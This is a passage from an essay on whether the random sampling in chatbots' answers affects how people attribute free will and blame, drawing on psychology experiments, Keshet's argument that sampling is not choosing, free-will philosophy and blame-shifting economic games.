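The participants' answers to another statement suggest why determinism had this effect. They were less willing to explain the machine's behaviour by what it wanted and believed when it was deterministic (an average of 2.54) than when it was indeterministic (3.66). This resembles bypassing, the assumption that a determined agent's wishes have no effect on what it does. The result also counts against the suggestion that people learn nothing new from hearing that a machine is determined. But nobody in the study read about a determined human, so the study does not show that the word "deterministic" excuses machines more than people. Björnsson and Shepherd also warn that participants may have answered most of the statements from a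 single general impression of how much of an agent the machine was.

Franklin, Awad and colleagues argue in *Unpredictable robots elicit responsibility attributions* (2023) that people are willing to hold a robot responsible when it does something its user or programmer could not have predicted. Björnsson and Shepherd's responsibility ratings for the unpredictable humanoid give this little support, but they asked about the machines in general and never described one doing anything wrong. For humans in a determined universe, people gave very different answers when asked about responsibility in general and when asked about Bill, who killed his family. They might also answer differently if told a story in which an unpredictable robot injures someone.

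### Unpredictable gadgets and the need for an explanation

People may also see a mind in an unpredictable machine because they want to understand it. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) reviews evidence that people attribute thoughts and intentions to things whose behaviour they need to explain or predict. In 2010, Waytz and his colleagues reported five studies of gadgets and robots. In one, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to think the computers had minds, though this correlation could also arise if people who see their computers as having minds remember more of the malfunctions. In three others, participants evaluated both predictable and unpredictable gadgets or robots, and attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. Brain regions associated with thinking about other minds were also more active when participants evaluated the unpredictable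 machines.

In the remaining study, all participants watched videos of a robot, but the researchers paid only some of them for predicting what it would do. The paid participants rated the robot as more humanlike. Payment increased their need to understand the robot, so that need itself seems to affect how humanlike a machine appears. Waytz describes a similar result from an experiment with marbles moved by an electromagnet. Participants who operated the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while those without control of it did so more often.

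If Ebert and Wegner are right that people see free choice wherever several outcomes were possible, people should see more of it in a chatbot once they learn that it samples its words. But if Waytz is right that people imagine a mind when they can't otherwise explain a machine's behaviour, learning about sampling should make the chatbot seem less like a person, because it gives them another explanation.

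The humanoid studies fit Ebert and Wegner's account better. Readers rated the machine as more conscious when they learned that it could act differently each time. They did not do so when they learned that its makers could not predict it, and in the third study the unpredictable machine scored slightly lower on consciousness than the predictable one (3.38 against 3.56). But those readers had no need to predict the humanoid themselves. Patients deciding whether to act on a chatbot's advice do need to know whether it is reliable, and they are more like the participants whom Waytz and his colleagues paid.

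A bad outcome can also make an agent seem more intentional. Waytz describes experiments by Carey Morewedge in which people played games for money with an unknown partner. When they lost money or got an unfair share, they were more likely to infer that the partner was an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer. Harmful advice might therefore seem more deliberate than good advice from the same chatbot, whatever its temperature. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley, who worked with Waytz on this research, gives the example of an owner who gets angry at a car that won't start, as if it had a mind. Malle and colleagues would not count such anger as blame, though, and Waytz does not report any measure of blame in these experiments.

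### Whether a machine that seems conscious gets more blame

Randomness could increase blame indirectly, by making a machine seem conscious, but only if people blame conscious machines more than unconscious ones. Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, tested this with 179 participants, who read about Sal, a humanoid machine that looks, talks and acts just like a human. In one version, machines like Sal feel pain, experience emotions and consciously deliberate about what to do. In the other, they behave the same way but are not conscious. Sal then notices a wallet that a man has left in a coffee shop, and either returns it or steals it.

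Participants rated Sal's free will at 4.98 on a six-point scale when he was conscious and 2.97 when he was not. Whether he stole the wallet or returned it made no significant difference. Shepherd reports that ratings of moral responsibility and of blame or praise closely followed those for free will, but gives no separate figures for them.

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall found a much smaller effect in a similar experiment, reported in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*. They analysed answers from 278 students, who read about humanoid robots that either had conscious experiences or only appeared to. The students rated the conscious robots about 0.3 points higher for free will on a seven-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They did not rate the conscious robots significantly higher for moral responsibility, a measure that included whether the robots deserved blame and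 punishment.

A difference in wording may explain part of the discrepancy. Shepherd's conscious machines deliberated consciously about what to do and his unconscious ones did not, so his descriptions included information about how Sal made decisions. Nahmias and colleagues' descriptions mentioned only pain, colours and emotions. Their participants also attributed more free will to robots that they thought could feel emotions, and this statistically accounted for the whole effect of consciousness. Judging the robots able to experience sights and sounds made no separate difference. The researchers think that people will regard an agent as free only if it cares about what happens. If they are right, random variation alone should do little to make a chatbot seem free, because answering differently on each run is no sign that it cares about the patient.

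They also varied whether the robots learned from experience or came fully programmed, but this had no detectable effect on any rating. They suspect that people think of robots as pre-programmed and that a few sentences do little to change this. Yet a few sentences about determinism lowered the ratings in the humanoid studies. People may care less about where a machine got its abilities than about whether it could have acted otherwise, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

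Even a large effect on perceived free will would not guarantee an effect on blame. In another of Shepherd's experiments, a man named Jim cannot consciously control his left hand, and the hand punches someone in a bar. When Jim was described as a violent man who enjoyed fights, participants tended to deny that he had punched the man of his own free will (an average of 2.91 out of 6), but they still tended to blame him (4.23). When he was described as a pacifist, average blame fell to 3.20. Shepherd thinks that the violent character gave participants a motive to blame Jim. A chatbot's reputation might affect blame in the same way, so an experimenter who wants to know about blame has to ask about it directly.

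### The missing experiment on chatbots

Research on mental-health chatbots is closer to a real user's situation. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (2025), Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado gave 298 people a story about a patient who harms herself a few hours after talking to either an AI therapist or a human one on a helpline. In their introduction, they contrast older chatbots, which followed a script, with language models, whose answers are probabilistic and harder to predict or control. Their experiment varied how much empathy the therapist showed and did not test this contrast. The highly empathetic therapist calmed the patient and guided her through breathing exercises, the moderately empathetic one followed a script without responding to what she said, and the least empathetic one was uncaring.

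The human therapist followed the script in the moderate version too, and no version mentioned chance. Comparing the scripted therapist with the others would therefore not separate the effect of rigidity from the effect of a lack of warmth.

The results are still relevant to unforeseeable errors. In the scripted and uncaring versions, participants thought the human therapist could have foreseen the harm better than the AI could, but they did not blame the AI significantly less. If people blame an AI for harm they think it was poorly placed to foresee, they may also blame it for harm caused by a chance error. With only about 50 participants for each version, though, Qiao and colleagues could have missed a modest difference in blame.

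None of these experiments varied the randomness of a language model's output and measured blame for a resulting harm, so several things about that case remain unknown despite the results from aliens and humanoids.

The aliens and humanoids in the randomness experiments harmed nobody. Ebert and Wegner asked about harm only hypothetically, and their aliens had no visible goal, so participants could not see them fail. The alien experiments therefore cannot show whether people who see a chatbot reverse its medical advice would attribute the reversal to choice or to a lack of skill.

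Participants also had no opportunity to blame anyone else. The aliens had no maker, and although scientists had built the humanoids, Björnsson and Shepherd asked only about the machines. Participants who withheld responsibility from the deterministic machine may have assigned it to the scientists or to nobody.

Another problem is that chatbot users may never notice the randomness. Viewers saw the alien's movements repeat or vary, and readers were told how the humanoid worked. A patient who asks a chatbot only once will not notice any randomness unless someone explains sampling or shows them several answers.

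The same chatbot can fit both of Björnsson and Shepherd's descriptions. If its arithmetic is consistent, it is deterministic when the random seed counts as an input and indeterministic when it doesn't. Both descriptions are accurate, but in the humanoid study a similar difference in wording was associated with a gap of more than a point in ratings of moral responsibility. After an accident, a company might prefer one description and an injured patient the other. The vignettes also treated randomness as all or nothing, so they cannot show whether people would react differently to an error that occurs in three runs out of ten and one that occurs once in a thousand.

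An experiment on the emergency case could hold the harm constant and vary only the explanation for the error. Participants would read that a chatbot told a patient to wait, that the patient suffered for it, and that the chatbot gets three in ten such cases wrong. In one version, it would fail at random in three runs out of ten, whoever the patient was. In another, it would always give the same answer to the same words, but three in ten patients would use words that led to the wrong answer. Both chatbots would therefore harm the same number of people. Otherwise, participants might blame the deterministic one more simply because it would fail everyone who typed that patient's words. A third group would be told nothing about how the chatbot worked, to show whether chance adds blame or determinism removes it. All participants would rate separately how much they blamed the chatbot, the company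 and the patient.

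## Whether sampling from probabilities is a kind of choosing

An experiment on the emergency case would show whom people blame when chance decides a chatbot's advice, but not whether they are right to blame them. People who watched the randomly moving alien tended to think it was choosing. A patient who sees a chatbot change its advice might also think it is choosing, and could be mistaken.

Keshet argues that drawing a token at random is not choosing it. He also concludes that large language models are not fit targets of praise or blame at all. These two claims rest on different grounds, though they are easy to confuse.

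### Keshet's four premises

The argument for the larger conclusion has four premises:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must be able to treat its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based models, which include most large language models, lack both of the things that the second premise requires.

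An agent has commitments if its actions express a stand that it can defend, revise or disown. When someone lies to a friend, the lie expresses such a stand, however bad, and the friend can demand an answer for it. If the same person hurts the friend during an epileptic seizure, the movement expresses no stand, and blame would be inappropriate.

Philosophers use *intentionality* for the property of being about something, which is different from intending to do something. Someone who looks at a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought about a dog, and is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C seems to be about something only because people read it that way. If the number is wrong, the thermometer is broken rather than mistaken. Keshet calls the thermometer's intentionality derived and the thought's intrinsic, because the thought has meaning for the person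 who thinks it.

His example of treating an action as one's own is a promise. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands the future act as something she is committed to. She can tell afterwards whether she kept it, and admit it if she didn't.

The third premise equates free will with acting for reasons, owning the act and controlling it. A person who weighs competing reasons and acts on the one she judges best has free will in this sense, whether or not her decision was determined.

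Keshet bases the fourth premise on the fact that language models learn to predict the next token of human-written text. He follows the philosopher John Searle in holding that someone can manipulate symbols by rules without understanding them, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in holding that symbols related only to other symbols have no meaning for the system that uses them. He thinks this argument also applies to models that take in images or sound, because studies find that text still dominates their answers. In his view it applies to reasoning models too. Such a model may generate several explanations and keep the most frequent one, but it does so because of a count or a score, without recognising that explanation as the better reason.

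### Testing the premises

Careless harm complicates the first premise. A nurse who forgets to read a patient's chart expresses no commitment, yet people blame her, and the path model of blame has a branch for cases like hers. The premise still holds if it applies to the agent rather than to each act. Unlike a thermometer, the nurse can take on duties and answer for neglecting them.

Companies are a harder case for the second premise. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that well-organised groups such as companies have goals, choose between options and control what they do. He cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who holds them morally responsible for what they do. But presumably no company has thoughts that mean something to the company itself, as distinct from the people in it. Someone who blames the chatbot's maker as a company, and not just its engineers, must therefore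 either reject the second premise or accept that a company can derive intentionality from its staff. If it can, Keshet would have to explain why a chatbot can't derive intentionality from its designers.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Keshet allows that physical processes may produce intrinsic intentionality, so a description of a model's mechanism cannot by itself show that the model has none. A neuroscientist could describe the brain of the person looking at the dog entirely in terms of firing neurons, and the thought would still be about a dog. List similarly argues that a correct description of an AI's algorithm does not rule out a description in terms of beliefs and goals. He cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict tokens might develop beliefs because beliefs help it predict. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark,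 who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and times.

Keshet could reply that a map also encodes places, but its intentionality is derived. But then no finding about a model's internal states would count against his view unless it also showed that those states meant something to the model, and he does not explain how anyone could test for that. He writes that there is no evidence of a first-person perspective in these systems, which is a weaker claim than the premise that they lack one.

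His statement that models do not sample during training is also out of date. In reinforcement learning, which companies now use widely, a model samples answers and the training software adjusts the model according to their scores. Current models are therefore not trained only on the statistics of human text, although a score for correct answers doesn't prove that a model understands them.

### What sampling adds to the argument

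The claim about sampling does not depend on any of this. Keshet writes that randomness brings indeterminacy rather than authorship, and his examples support this. One of the ways he lists to pick a token is to always take the most probable one, which involves no chance, and he reaches the same verdict on models that do this. Thinking Machines Lab did not change its model's commitments when it made its server return the same essay a thousand times. Raising the temperature would also not remove intrinsic intentionality from a model that had it.

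So his conclusion does not depend on the claim in his paper's title, *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. The claim is still a useful reply to anyone who argues that a chatbot must have chosen its answer because it could have given another.

Someone who uses a random draw can still be making a choice. A person who can't decide between two restaurants may toss a coin to settle it. She chooses to rely on the toss, and can be held responsible for that, even though she doesn't choose how the coin lands. A company that uses random sampling to generate its chatbot's medical advice is in a similar position, whether or not the chatbot itself makes choices.

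### Four objections and Keshet's replies

In an appendix, Keshet answers four objections, none of which depends on randomness. The first comes from Daniel Dennett, who held that anything is an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires, a method he called the intentional stance. Keshet replies that treating a system as if it had beliefs is only a way to anticipate its behaviour. This reply works against Dennett's definition but not against the version List defends, in which successful prediction is evidence of agency rather than its definition. List thinks we could come to accept that machines have beliefs for the same reason physicists accept that gravity is real, which is that it explains so much.

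Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a machine with the right organisation would have real beliefs. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. This misses part of the functionalist view, which is usually concerned with the causes inside a system as well as its behaviour. Keshet adds that even complex functional organisation is not enough without intrinsic meaning. Functionalists deny this, and neither side offers an argument here that should persuade the other.

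Compatibilists might object that free will needs only the right kind of causes, typically processes that respond to reasons. Keshet accepts this account but denies that models meet it, because statistical correlations govern what they do. Yet a chatbot changes its advice when a patient mentions a new symptom, which at least looks like responding to a reason. To deny that this counts as responding to reasons, Keshet has to require that the model recognise the symptom *as* a reason, and that reopens the dispute about intrinsic intentionality.

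He replies more convincingly to the last objection, that models produce sophisticated moral arguments. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either position as binding. Moral language alone is therefore poor evidence of moral agency. But people also contradict themselves, and he offers no test for his further claim that models cannot reconcile such statements.

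Repeated sampling can help show whether a chatbot has stable beliefs, although the randomness neither creates nor destroys them. If a chatbot classifies the same symptoms as an emergency in some runs but not in others, there is reason to doubt that it has a settled belief about them. This evidence is not conclusive, because the model might consistently represent the case as uncertain while the software turns that uncertainty into different answers.

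### Replaying a decision

Philosophers worried about chance in human decisions long before language models existed. Libertarians about free will believe that people have it and that it requires indeterminism. Their opponents reply that an undetermined decision would be a matter of luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives the example of a person who decides to steal, although right up to that moment she might have decided not to. Nothing about her or the world beforehand accounts for the difference. According to the objection, if the difference is just luck, she can't be responsible for what she decided.

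Peter van Inwagen, who believes in free will but regards it as a mystery, used the rollback argument to illustrate the worry that an undetermined decision is a matter of chance. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and nothing determines what she will do. God then repeatedly returns the universe to exactly the state it was in before her decision and lets events run again. In the passage that Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* (2012) reproduces, Alice tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times. Anyone watching would come to think that the outcome of the next replay was a matter of chance. The original decision was no different from a replay, so it would seem to be a matter of chance too.

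In *Free Acts and Chance*, Buchak breaks van Inwagen's argument into steps: with enough replays, the share in which Alice lies would settle on some value; that value would be the probability that she lies on any one occasion, including the real one; and an act with a definite probability isn't free. Most critics have attacked the last step, but Buchak attacks the first. Van Inwagen expects the share to settle because of the law of large numbers, which applies only to events that already have a fixed probability, and whether Alice's act has one is the point at issue. She might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90 and tell the truth in the next 900. She would then have lied in 91% of the first 100 replays but only about 9% of the first 1,000, and if the pattern continued, the share would never settle.

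Another reply, which Shabo attributes to Laura Ekstrom in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, is that "chance" has two meanings. An event may be a matter of chance because its probability was less than 1, or because it happened without intention or purpose. Undetermined decisions are chancy in the first sense, but only the second clearly rules out free will. Shabo thinks the worry remains even if we avoid the word "chance", because libertarians still have to explain how an undetermined decision differs from the output of a randomising machine.

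### Pressing "regenerate"

Many chatbots have a button that produces a new answer to the same question. Pressing it repeatedly resembles Alice's replays, except that God restores everything, while the button restores only the conversation, not the random numbers or the batch. If someone restored those as well, a chatbot with an ordinary pseudo-random generator would give the same answer in all thousand replays. Different answers from the button therefore do not show that the chatbot could have done otherwise with the whole past unchanged, which is the sense libertarians care about. A chatbot that took its random numbers from undetermined physical events would have alternatives in that sense, but nobody could tell the two apart by reading their answers, and it is hard to see why a patient should blame one more than the other.

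In another respect the argument fits a chatbot better than it fits Alice. Nobody knows whether her lie had a definite probability, but a chatbot's advice does, at least for a fixed model, fixed settings and consistent arithmetic. The model never computes a probability for "tell the patient to wait", but its probabilities for single tokens imply one:

$$P(\text{advice}) = \sum_{\text{texts that give it}} \; \prod_i p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{question and earlier tokens})$$

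The product is the probability of one complete text, and the sum adds up these probabilities for every text that gives that advice. If nothing changes between runs, the law of large numbers implies that the share of bad answers will almost certainly settle close to this total. Buchak's defence of Alice therefore cannot be used for a chatbot.

Shabo's imaginary machines are more like a sampler than Alice is. His Randomizer uses quantum events to light either a red lamp or a white one, and Clara bets on red and turns the key. It may be up to her whether a lamp lights, but nobody controls which one. Scientists have also hidden a smaller randomiser in her head that can scramble her deliberations, making her equally likely to turn the key or decline the bet. Sometimes the implant fails to switch on, and her own undetermined deliberations happen to give the same even odds. Shabo challenges libertarians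 to explain why her decision is up to her in that case if it isn't when the implant works.

Clara's reasons have no effect on the implant, whereas the patient's symptoms affect the odds of a sampler's draw. Only at extremely high temperatures would the sampler resemble the implant. As $T$ grows, every $z_i/T$ approaches 0, so every $e^{z_i/T}$ approaches 1 and all tokens become equally likely whatever the patient has written. At ordinary temperatures, an answer can depend heavily on the symptoms and still vary. A sampler is therefore a much better instrument than a coin, but its draw still isn't anybody's choice.

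A chatbot's maker sets its odds through training and the temperature, whereas Clara did not set the Randomizer's. In a libertarian reply to the luck objection, Alfred Mele suggests that people become responsible for undetermined decisions partly because their earlier acts shaped the odds. A child who decides not to grab his sister's toy deserves a little credit, and as he grows up he gains more influence over how likely he is to do such things. A chatbot's odds come mainly from its developers' decisions, so by Mele's reasoning responsibility traces back to them rather than to the chatbot.

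### What libertarians and compatibilists need besides chance

Robert Kane developed one of the best-known libertarian answers. In his essay in *Free Will*, he describes a husband who swings his arm at his wife's glass table in a rage, intending to break it. Undetermined events in his nerves make it uncertain whether he will succeed. If the table breaks, "chance did it, not me" is a poor excuse, because he did what he was trying to do.

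Kane thinks free will originates in decisions where a person is torn between two options. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop out of conscience and to go on out of ambition. He suggests that two networks in her brain pursue these aims at once, and that each adds undetermined noise to the other. Whichever she does, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do, for reasons she endorses at that moment.

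Critics doubt that anyone tries to make two incompatible decisions at once, or that doing so would be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers another problem more fundamental. The husband is responsible partly because he was free in trying to break the table, so the businesswoman's efforts would have to be free as well, and an account of her freedom can't take that for granted. Kane has not clearly solved this problem, but even if he had, his account would not fit a chatbot. In the example with "now" and "soon", nothing is trying to produce both words, and the random number comes from a generator unconnected to either. The variation left at temperature zero looks a little more like the businesswoman's conflict because it appears where two options are nearly tied, but the disturbance comes from other users' requests.

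Kane argues that undetermined alternatives aren't enough for free will. In one of his examples, an assassin aims at a prime minister, but an undetermined event makes his arm twitch and he kills an aide. He could have done otherwise, but only by accident. Kane also imagines a world where God has fixed everyone's motives but left many of their successes and failures to chance. People there would often have undetermined alternatives, but in his view they would lack free will. A chatbot resembles these people, assuming it has motives at all, because its developers have shaped its scores and its software then draws at random. So even if free will needs indeterminism, as Kane thinks, sampling gives us no reason to think a chatbot has free will.

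Compatibilists can accept most of the rollback argument. If Alice's decision can be free even when her reasons determine it, her freedom doesn't depend on whether replays come out differently. Compatibilists also ask libertarians what indeterminism adds to a person's control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the simplest libertarian theories of this kind take a compatibilist account and add only that the causes of the act might have failed to produce it. Some libertarians answer that this addition gives the person a real ability to do otherwise. Neither side thinks randomness could replace the person's reasons.

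### The case for free will in some AI systems

Several philosophers disagree with Keshet and think that AI systems can have free will. List proposes three conditions for free will: the system must be an intentional agent, which acts on beliefs and desires; it must have alternative possibilities; and its beliefs and desires must control what it does. His test is whether our best explanation of the system has to treat it as meeting these conditions. He says a thermostat and a basic chess computer fail, because a mechanical explanation is simpler and just as good. But a purely mechanical explanation may be unworkable for a very complex AI system, and in that case he thinks the system could have free will to some degree. He does not claim that any current system qualifies.

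Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, does make that claim, using the same three conditions. He discusses agents that combine a language model with memory and planning, which lets them set goals, break them into steps and adjust to feedback. His examples include Voyager, which plays the video game *Minecraft*, and a fictional military drone. He says these agents have functional free will, a label List avoids because it suggests a lesser kind of free will.

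Randomness plays almost no part in List's account of free will or in that of *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024). List says outright that neither indeterministic algorithms nor unpredictability is required. His friends can predict that he will order a drink without alcohol because they know his preferences, but he still chooses it. *Moral Agency in Silico* treats language models as deterministic and still grants them degrees of free will, based on how far they respond to reasons and can evaluate themselves.

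But if a chatbot's algorithm is deterministic, it is not obvious how it could have alternatives. List argues that what is possible depends on the level of description. Only one answer can follow from all the numbers stored in the server, including the seed. Several answers remain possible given only the patient's symptoms and the chatbot's beliefs and goals, because many different sets of stored numbers fit that description. He holds that the second level is the one that counts for free will.

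An incompatibilist will object that describing the chatbot in less detail doesn't give it an ability it lacked. A tossed coin also has two possible outcomes if the description leaves out the force of the toss. List can reply that nobody needs to treat a coin as an agent to explain where it lands. That reply makes intentional agency decisive, as it was for Keshet. List and Keshet disagree about whether machines can have intentional agency, but both hold that a random number generator cannot provide it.

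On the third condition, randomness can count against free will. List says that a belief or intention controls an action if the action would not have happened without it and would still have happened with it in similar circumstances. Suppose that GPT-5 has the goal of sending emergencies to hospital. In the emergency case, identical wording sometimes got safe advice and sometimes unsafe advice, so even if the goal stayed the same, the action did not reliably follow from it. In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela likewise contrasts causal control with randomness and outside coercion. On this account, sampling does not reduce control if it varies only the wording. In GPT-4.5-preview, for example, sampling never turned a right answer into a wrong one, so it did not stop the model from settling what to advise. Two models that are equally random token by token can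 therefore differ in how much control they have over their advice, depending on which words the randomness affects.

Even a system with free will in this sense might not deserve blame. List thinks great apes probably have free will, but that moral responsibility also requires moral cognition, which animals largely lack. He could therefore agree with Keshet that it makes no sense to blame today's chatbots. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela says developers pass their own moral convictions on to AI and need to know enough moral philosophy to do it well.

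Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with designers, companies, users and institutions, but his premises show at most that it does not lie with the model. A person or company deserves blame for the patient's harm only if they did something wrong themselves, such as failing to run a test that would have revealed the error. If the error was so rare that no reasonable amount of testing would have found it, and nobody was careless in any other way, perhaps no one deserves blame.

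## Who is blamed when chance decides the outcome

A company that offers patients a chatbot with randomly sampled answers affects the odds of a bad answer but doesn't pick each one. It is like a player who picks which die to roll. Economists and psychologists have studied people in that position using games for small sums of money. One player decides how to divide the money or leaves it to chance, and another can then take some of the first player's share. The amount taken is only a rough measure of how responsible the second player thinks the first is, because people also take money to even out an unequal result, whoever caused it.

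### Offers from a random device

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People usually refuse offers of less than about a quarter of the total. In *When social outcomes aren't fair*, Blount (1995) found that people accept small offers more often when a random device makes them than when a person does. The split is just as unequal in both cases, so inequality alone can't explain the refusals. People seem to refuse because they don't want someone to profit from treating them badly.

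In Blount's experiment, a random device made the offer instead of a person. A chatbot also answers partly by chance, but a company decided to give it to users. Games in which a player chooses the odds are therefore a closer comparison.

### Picking the die

In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) had one player, the roller, divide $10 with a recipient by choosing and rolling one of three dice. With the selfish die, a roll of 1 to 4 gave the roller all $10, a 5 split the money evenly and a 6 gave it all to the recipient. The second die usually produced an even split, and the third usually gave the recipient everything. Any die could produce any of these results, so a roller who meant to be fair might still end up with all the money.

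Recipients could raise or lower the roller's payoff by up to $9, at no cost to themselves. Before they knew which die the roller had picked or how it had landed, they wrote down a response to each of the nine combinations. The experimenters carried out these responses in only one game in ten, so that a roller who picked the fair die would seem to be acting out of decency rather than fear of punishment.

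The result of the roll mattered about three times as much as the choice of die. When the roller got all the money, recipients' responses left the roller $4.29 worse off on average than after an even split. Picking the selfish die instead of the fair one cost the roller $1.47. Of the 30 recipients, 11 responded to the result alone, 14 responded to both the result and the die, and none responded to the die alone. The other five added $9 whatever happened. Confusion about the dice is an unlikely explanation, since 28 of the 30 mentioned the most probable result when they explained which die they expected the roller to pick.

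Part of the $4.29 did not depend on the roller's choice. In another version, rollers had to use a single die that gave all three results equal chances. Recipients still responded $2.17 less favourably when the roller got everything than when the money was split evenly, presumably to even things out. The remaining $2.12 appeared only when the roller had picked the die. In a third version, rollers set the split directly, and the gap between responses to a selfish split and a fair one was $5.77. That is close to the sum of $1.47 for the selfish choice, $2.17 for the unequal result and $2.12 for the roller having had some control over the result.

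The recipients were judging rolls that had cost them money, and punishment was free. Both were also true in the version without a choice of die, so they do not easily explain the extra $2.12. This suggests that people who can influence the odds get punished for bad luck as well as for bad choices, though an uninvolved observer might care less about the result.

### Leaving the choice to a person or a die

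Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, asked what happens when someone avoids a decision. They put players in groups of four with 20 points to divide. A fair split gave everyone 5 points. An unfair one gave 9 points each to the decider and a second player, and 1 point each to two receivers. The decider could choose a split or hand over the choice, in some games to the second player and in others to a die that picked the unfair split 40% of the time. One receiver could then give up a point to deduct up to seven from the others. The table shows how many points the decider lost on average.

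| What happened | Games with the option of a person | Games with the option of a die |
|---|---|---|
| Decider chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 4.64 |
| Decider handed over the choice, split was unfair | 1.31 | 2.98 |
| Decider handed over the choice, split was fair | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Decider chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Leaving the choice to a second player reduced the first player's punishment for an unfair split by about 70%, and leaving it to a die reduced it by about 36%. When the second player chose the unfair split, that player lost 3.96 points, so most of the punishment moved to them. When the die roll produced the unfair split, the second player lost only 0.68 points and nobody could take points from the die, so some of the punishment was not given to anyone.

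The die also protected deciders enough to give those who used it the highest expected score. They could expect to finish with 5.07 points, compared with 4.82 for deciders who chose the fair split and 4.36 for those who chose the unfair one. In these games, 39% of deciders used the die.

To explain the pattern, Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people hold a player responsible for an unfair result to the extent that the player's move made it more likely. Their measure assigns no responsibility to chance. Suppose receivers put the probability of an unfair split at 20% before anyone moves. A decider who leaves the choice to the die raises this to 40%. If the die then lands on the unfair split, the decider is fully responsible, because no other player raised the probability. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based only on the result or on the decider's intentions.

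This measure of responsibility doesn't explain why deciders who used the die lost about a third less to punishment than those who chose the unfair split directly, since it rates both as equally responsible. The measure also depends on what people expected beforehand. Given how deciders actually behaved in the games with a die, the chance of an unfair split was about 49% before anyone moved, so using the die lowered that chance. The measure can account for the punishment only if receivers expected deciders to be fairer than they were. A similar question would arise about a chatbot that gives bad advice less often than the telephone helpline it replaced. People who compare it with the helpline may blame the company less than people who compare it with perfect advice.

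*Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) describes a later version of the game in which the player who received the decision could choose only between two unfair splits. Receivers punished this player more than when the decider had chosen an unfair split directly. They did not punish the player more when the player could only trigger a random draw between the two splits. A patient who types a question into a chatbot also does little more than trigger a draw, so the result suggests patients would attract little blame for the outcome.

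### From dice to developers

Applying these results to AI companies is an inference, because the players were individuals and the outcomes were small sums of money. The odds were also public, so a roller knew exactly how likely the selfish die was to give a selfish result, whereas a company may not know how often its chatbot fails until it has run tests. Rollers gained directly from a selfish result, while a company gains from selling a cheap or popular chatbot, not from the bad answer itself, which should make people more lenient towards the company. But its ability to study failures and change the odds before the next request should make them less lenient.

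Some later experiments replace the die with an algorithm. Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain’t blaming you*, had one participant entrust a risky investment to another, who could decide alone or use an algorithm. The first participant then rewarded or penalised the second, sometimes before learning the investment's outcome and sometimes after. The outcome strongly influenced the evaluations whether the person or the algorithm had made the decision, so luck seems to affect evaluations even when no dice are involved.

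It is less certain whether relying on an algorithm shields a person from blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment with 149 participants in which people solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count. For one group the agent was another participant, and for the other an algorithm with the same error rate. The experiment's software drew one of the ten answers at random, and a third person got extra money only if that answer was correct. The third person could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to 40 units.

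The average adjustment was a reward even after a wrong answer. In the group with an algorithm, people who had relied on it got 12.96 units and those who had used their own answers got 8.53, a statistically significant difference. In the group with a human agent, people who had relied on the agent got 8.26 units and those who had used their own answers got 7.29, which was not a significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines help people escape punishment more than human agents do.

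The evidence for that comparison is weak. The researchers tested each gap separately but did not test whether one was larger. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a difference of this size about one time in five. When the answer was correct, people who relied on the algorithm also got 3.22 units more than those who used their own answers, so any leniency may not be specific to failures. Whether the answer was correct had a much larger effect than whether people relied on the algorithm. Those who relied on it got 27.00 units after a correct answer, about 14 more than after a wrong one.

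Other studies have found mixed results. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, describe an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than to a person. In *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), borrowers were less likely to repay a loan when the lender had delegated the lending decision, and least likely when an algorithm had made it. The borrowers' explanation was that the lender had put in little effort. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people held a human more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person.

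In another experiment, selfish advice reduced the punishment of those who followed it by about the same amount whether it came from an AI or a human. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, asked 633 Americans to judge people who had kept 100 points for themselves instead of taking 60 and giving 40 to charity. The evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three away from the selfish person. They spent an average of 5.41 points on people who had received no advice, 4.35 when a human adviser had recommended the selfish option and 4.33 when GPT-4 had. They considered those who followed the AI more responsible than those who followed a human, but punished both about equally.

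None of these experiments compared an algorithm that behaves randomly with one that always does the same thing. They suggest that people will judge whoever relied on a machine much more harshly after a bad result, but they don't establish whether people will put some of the blame on the machine.

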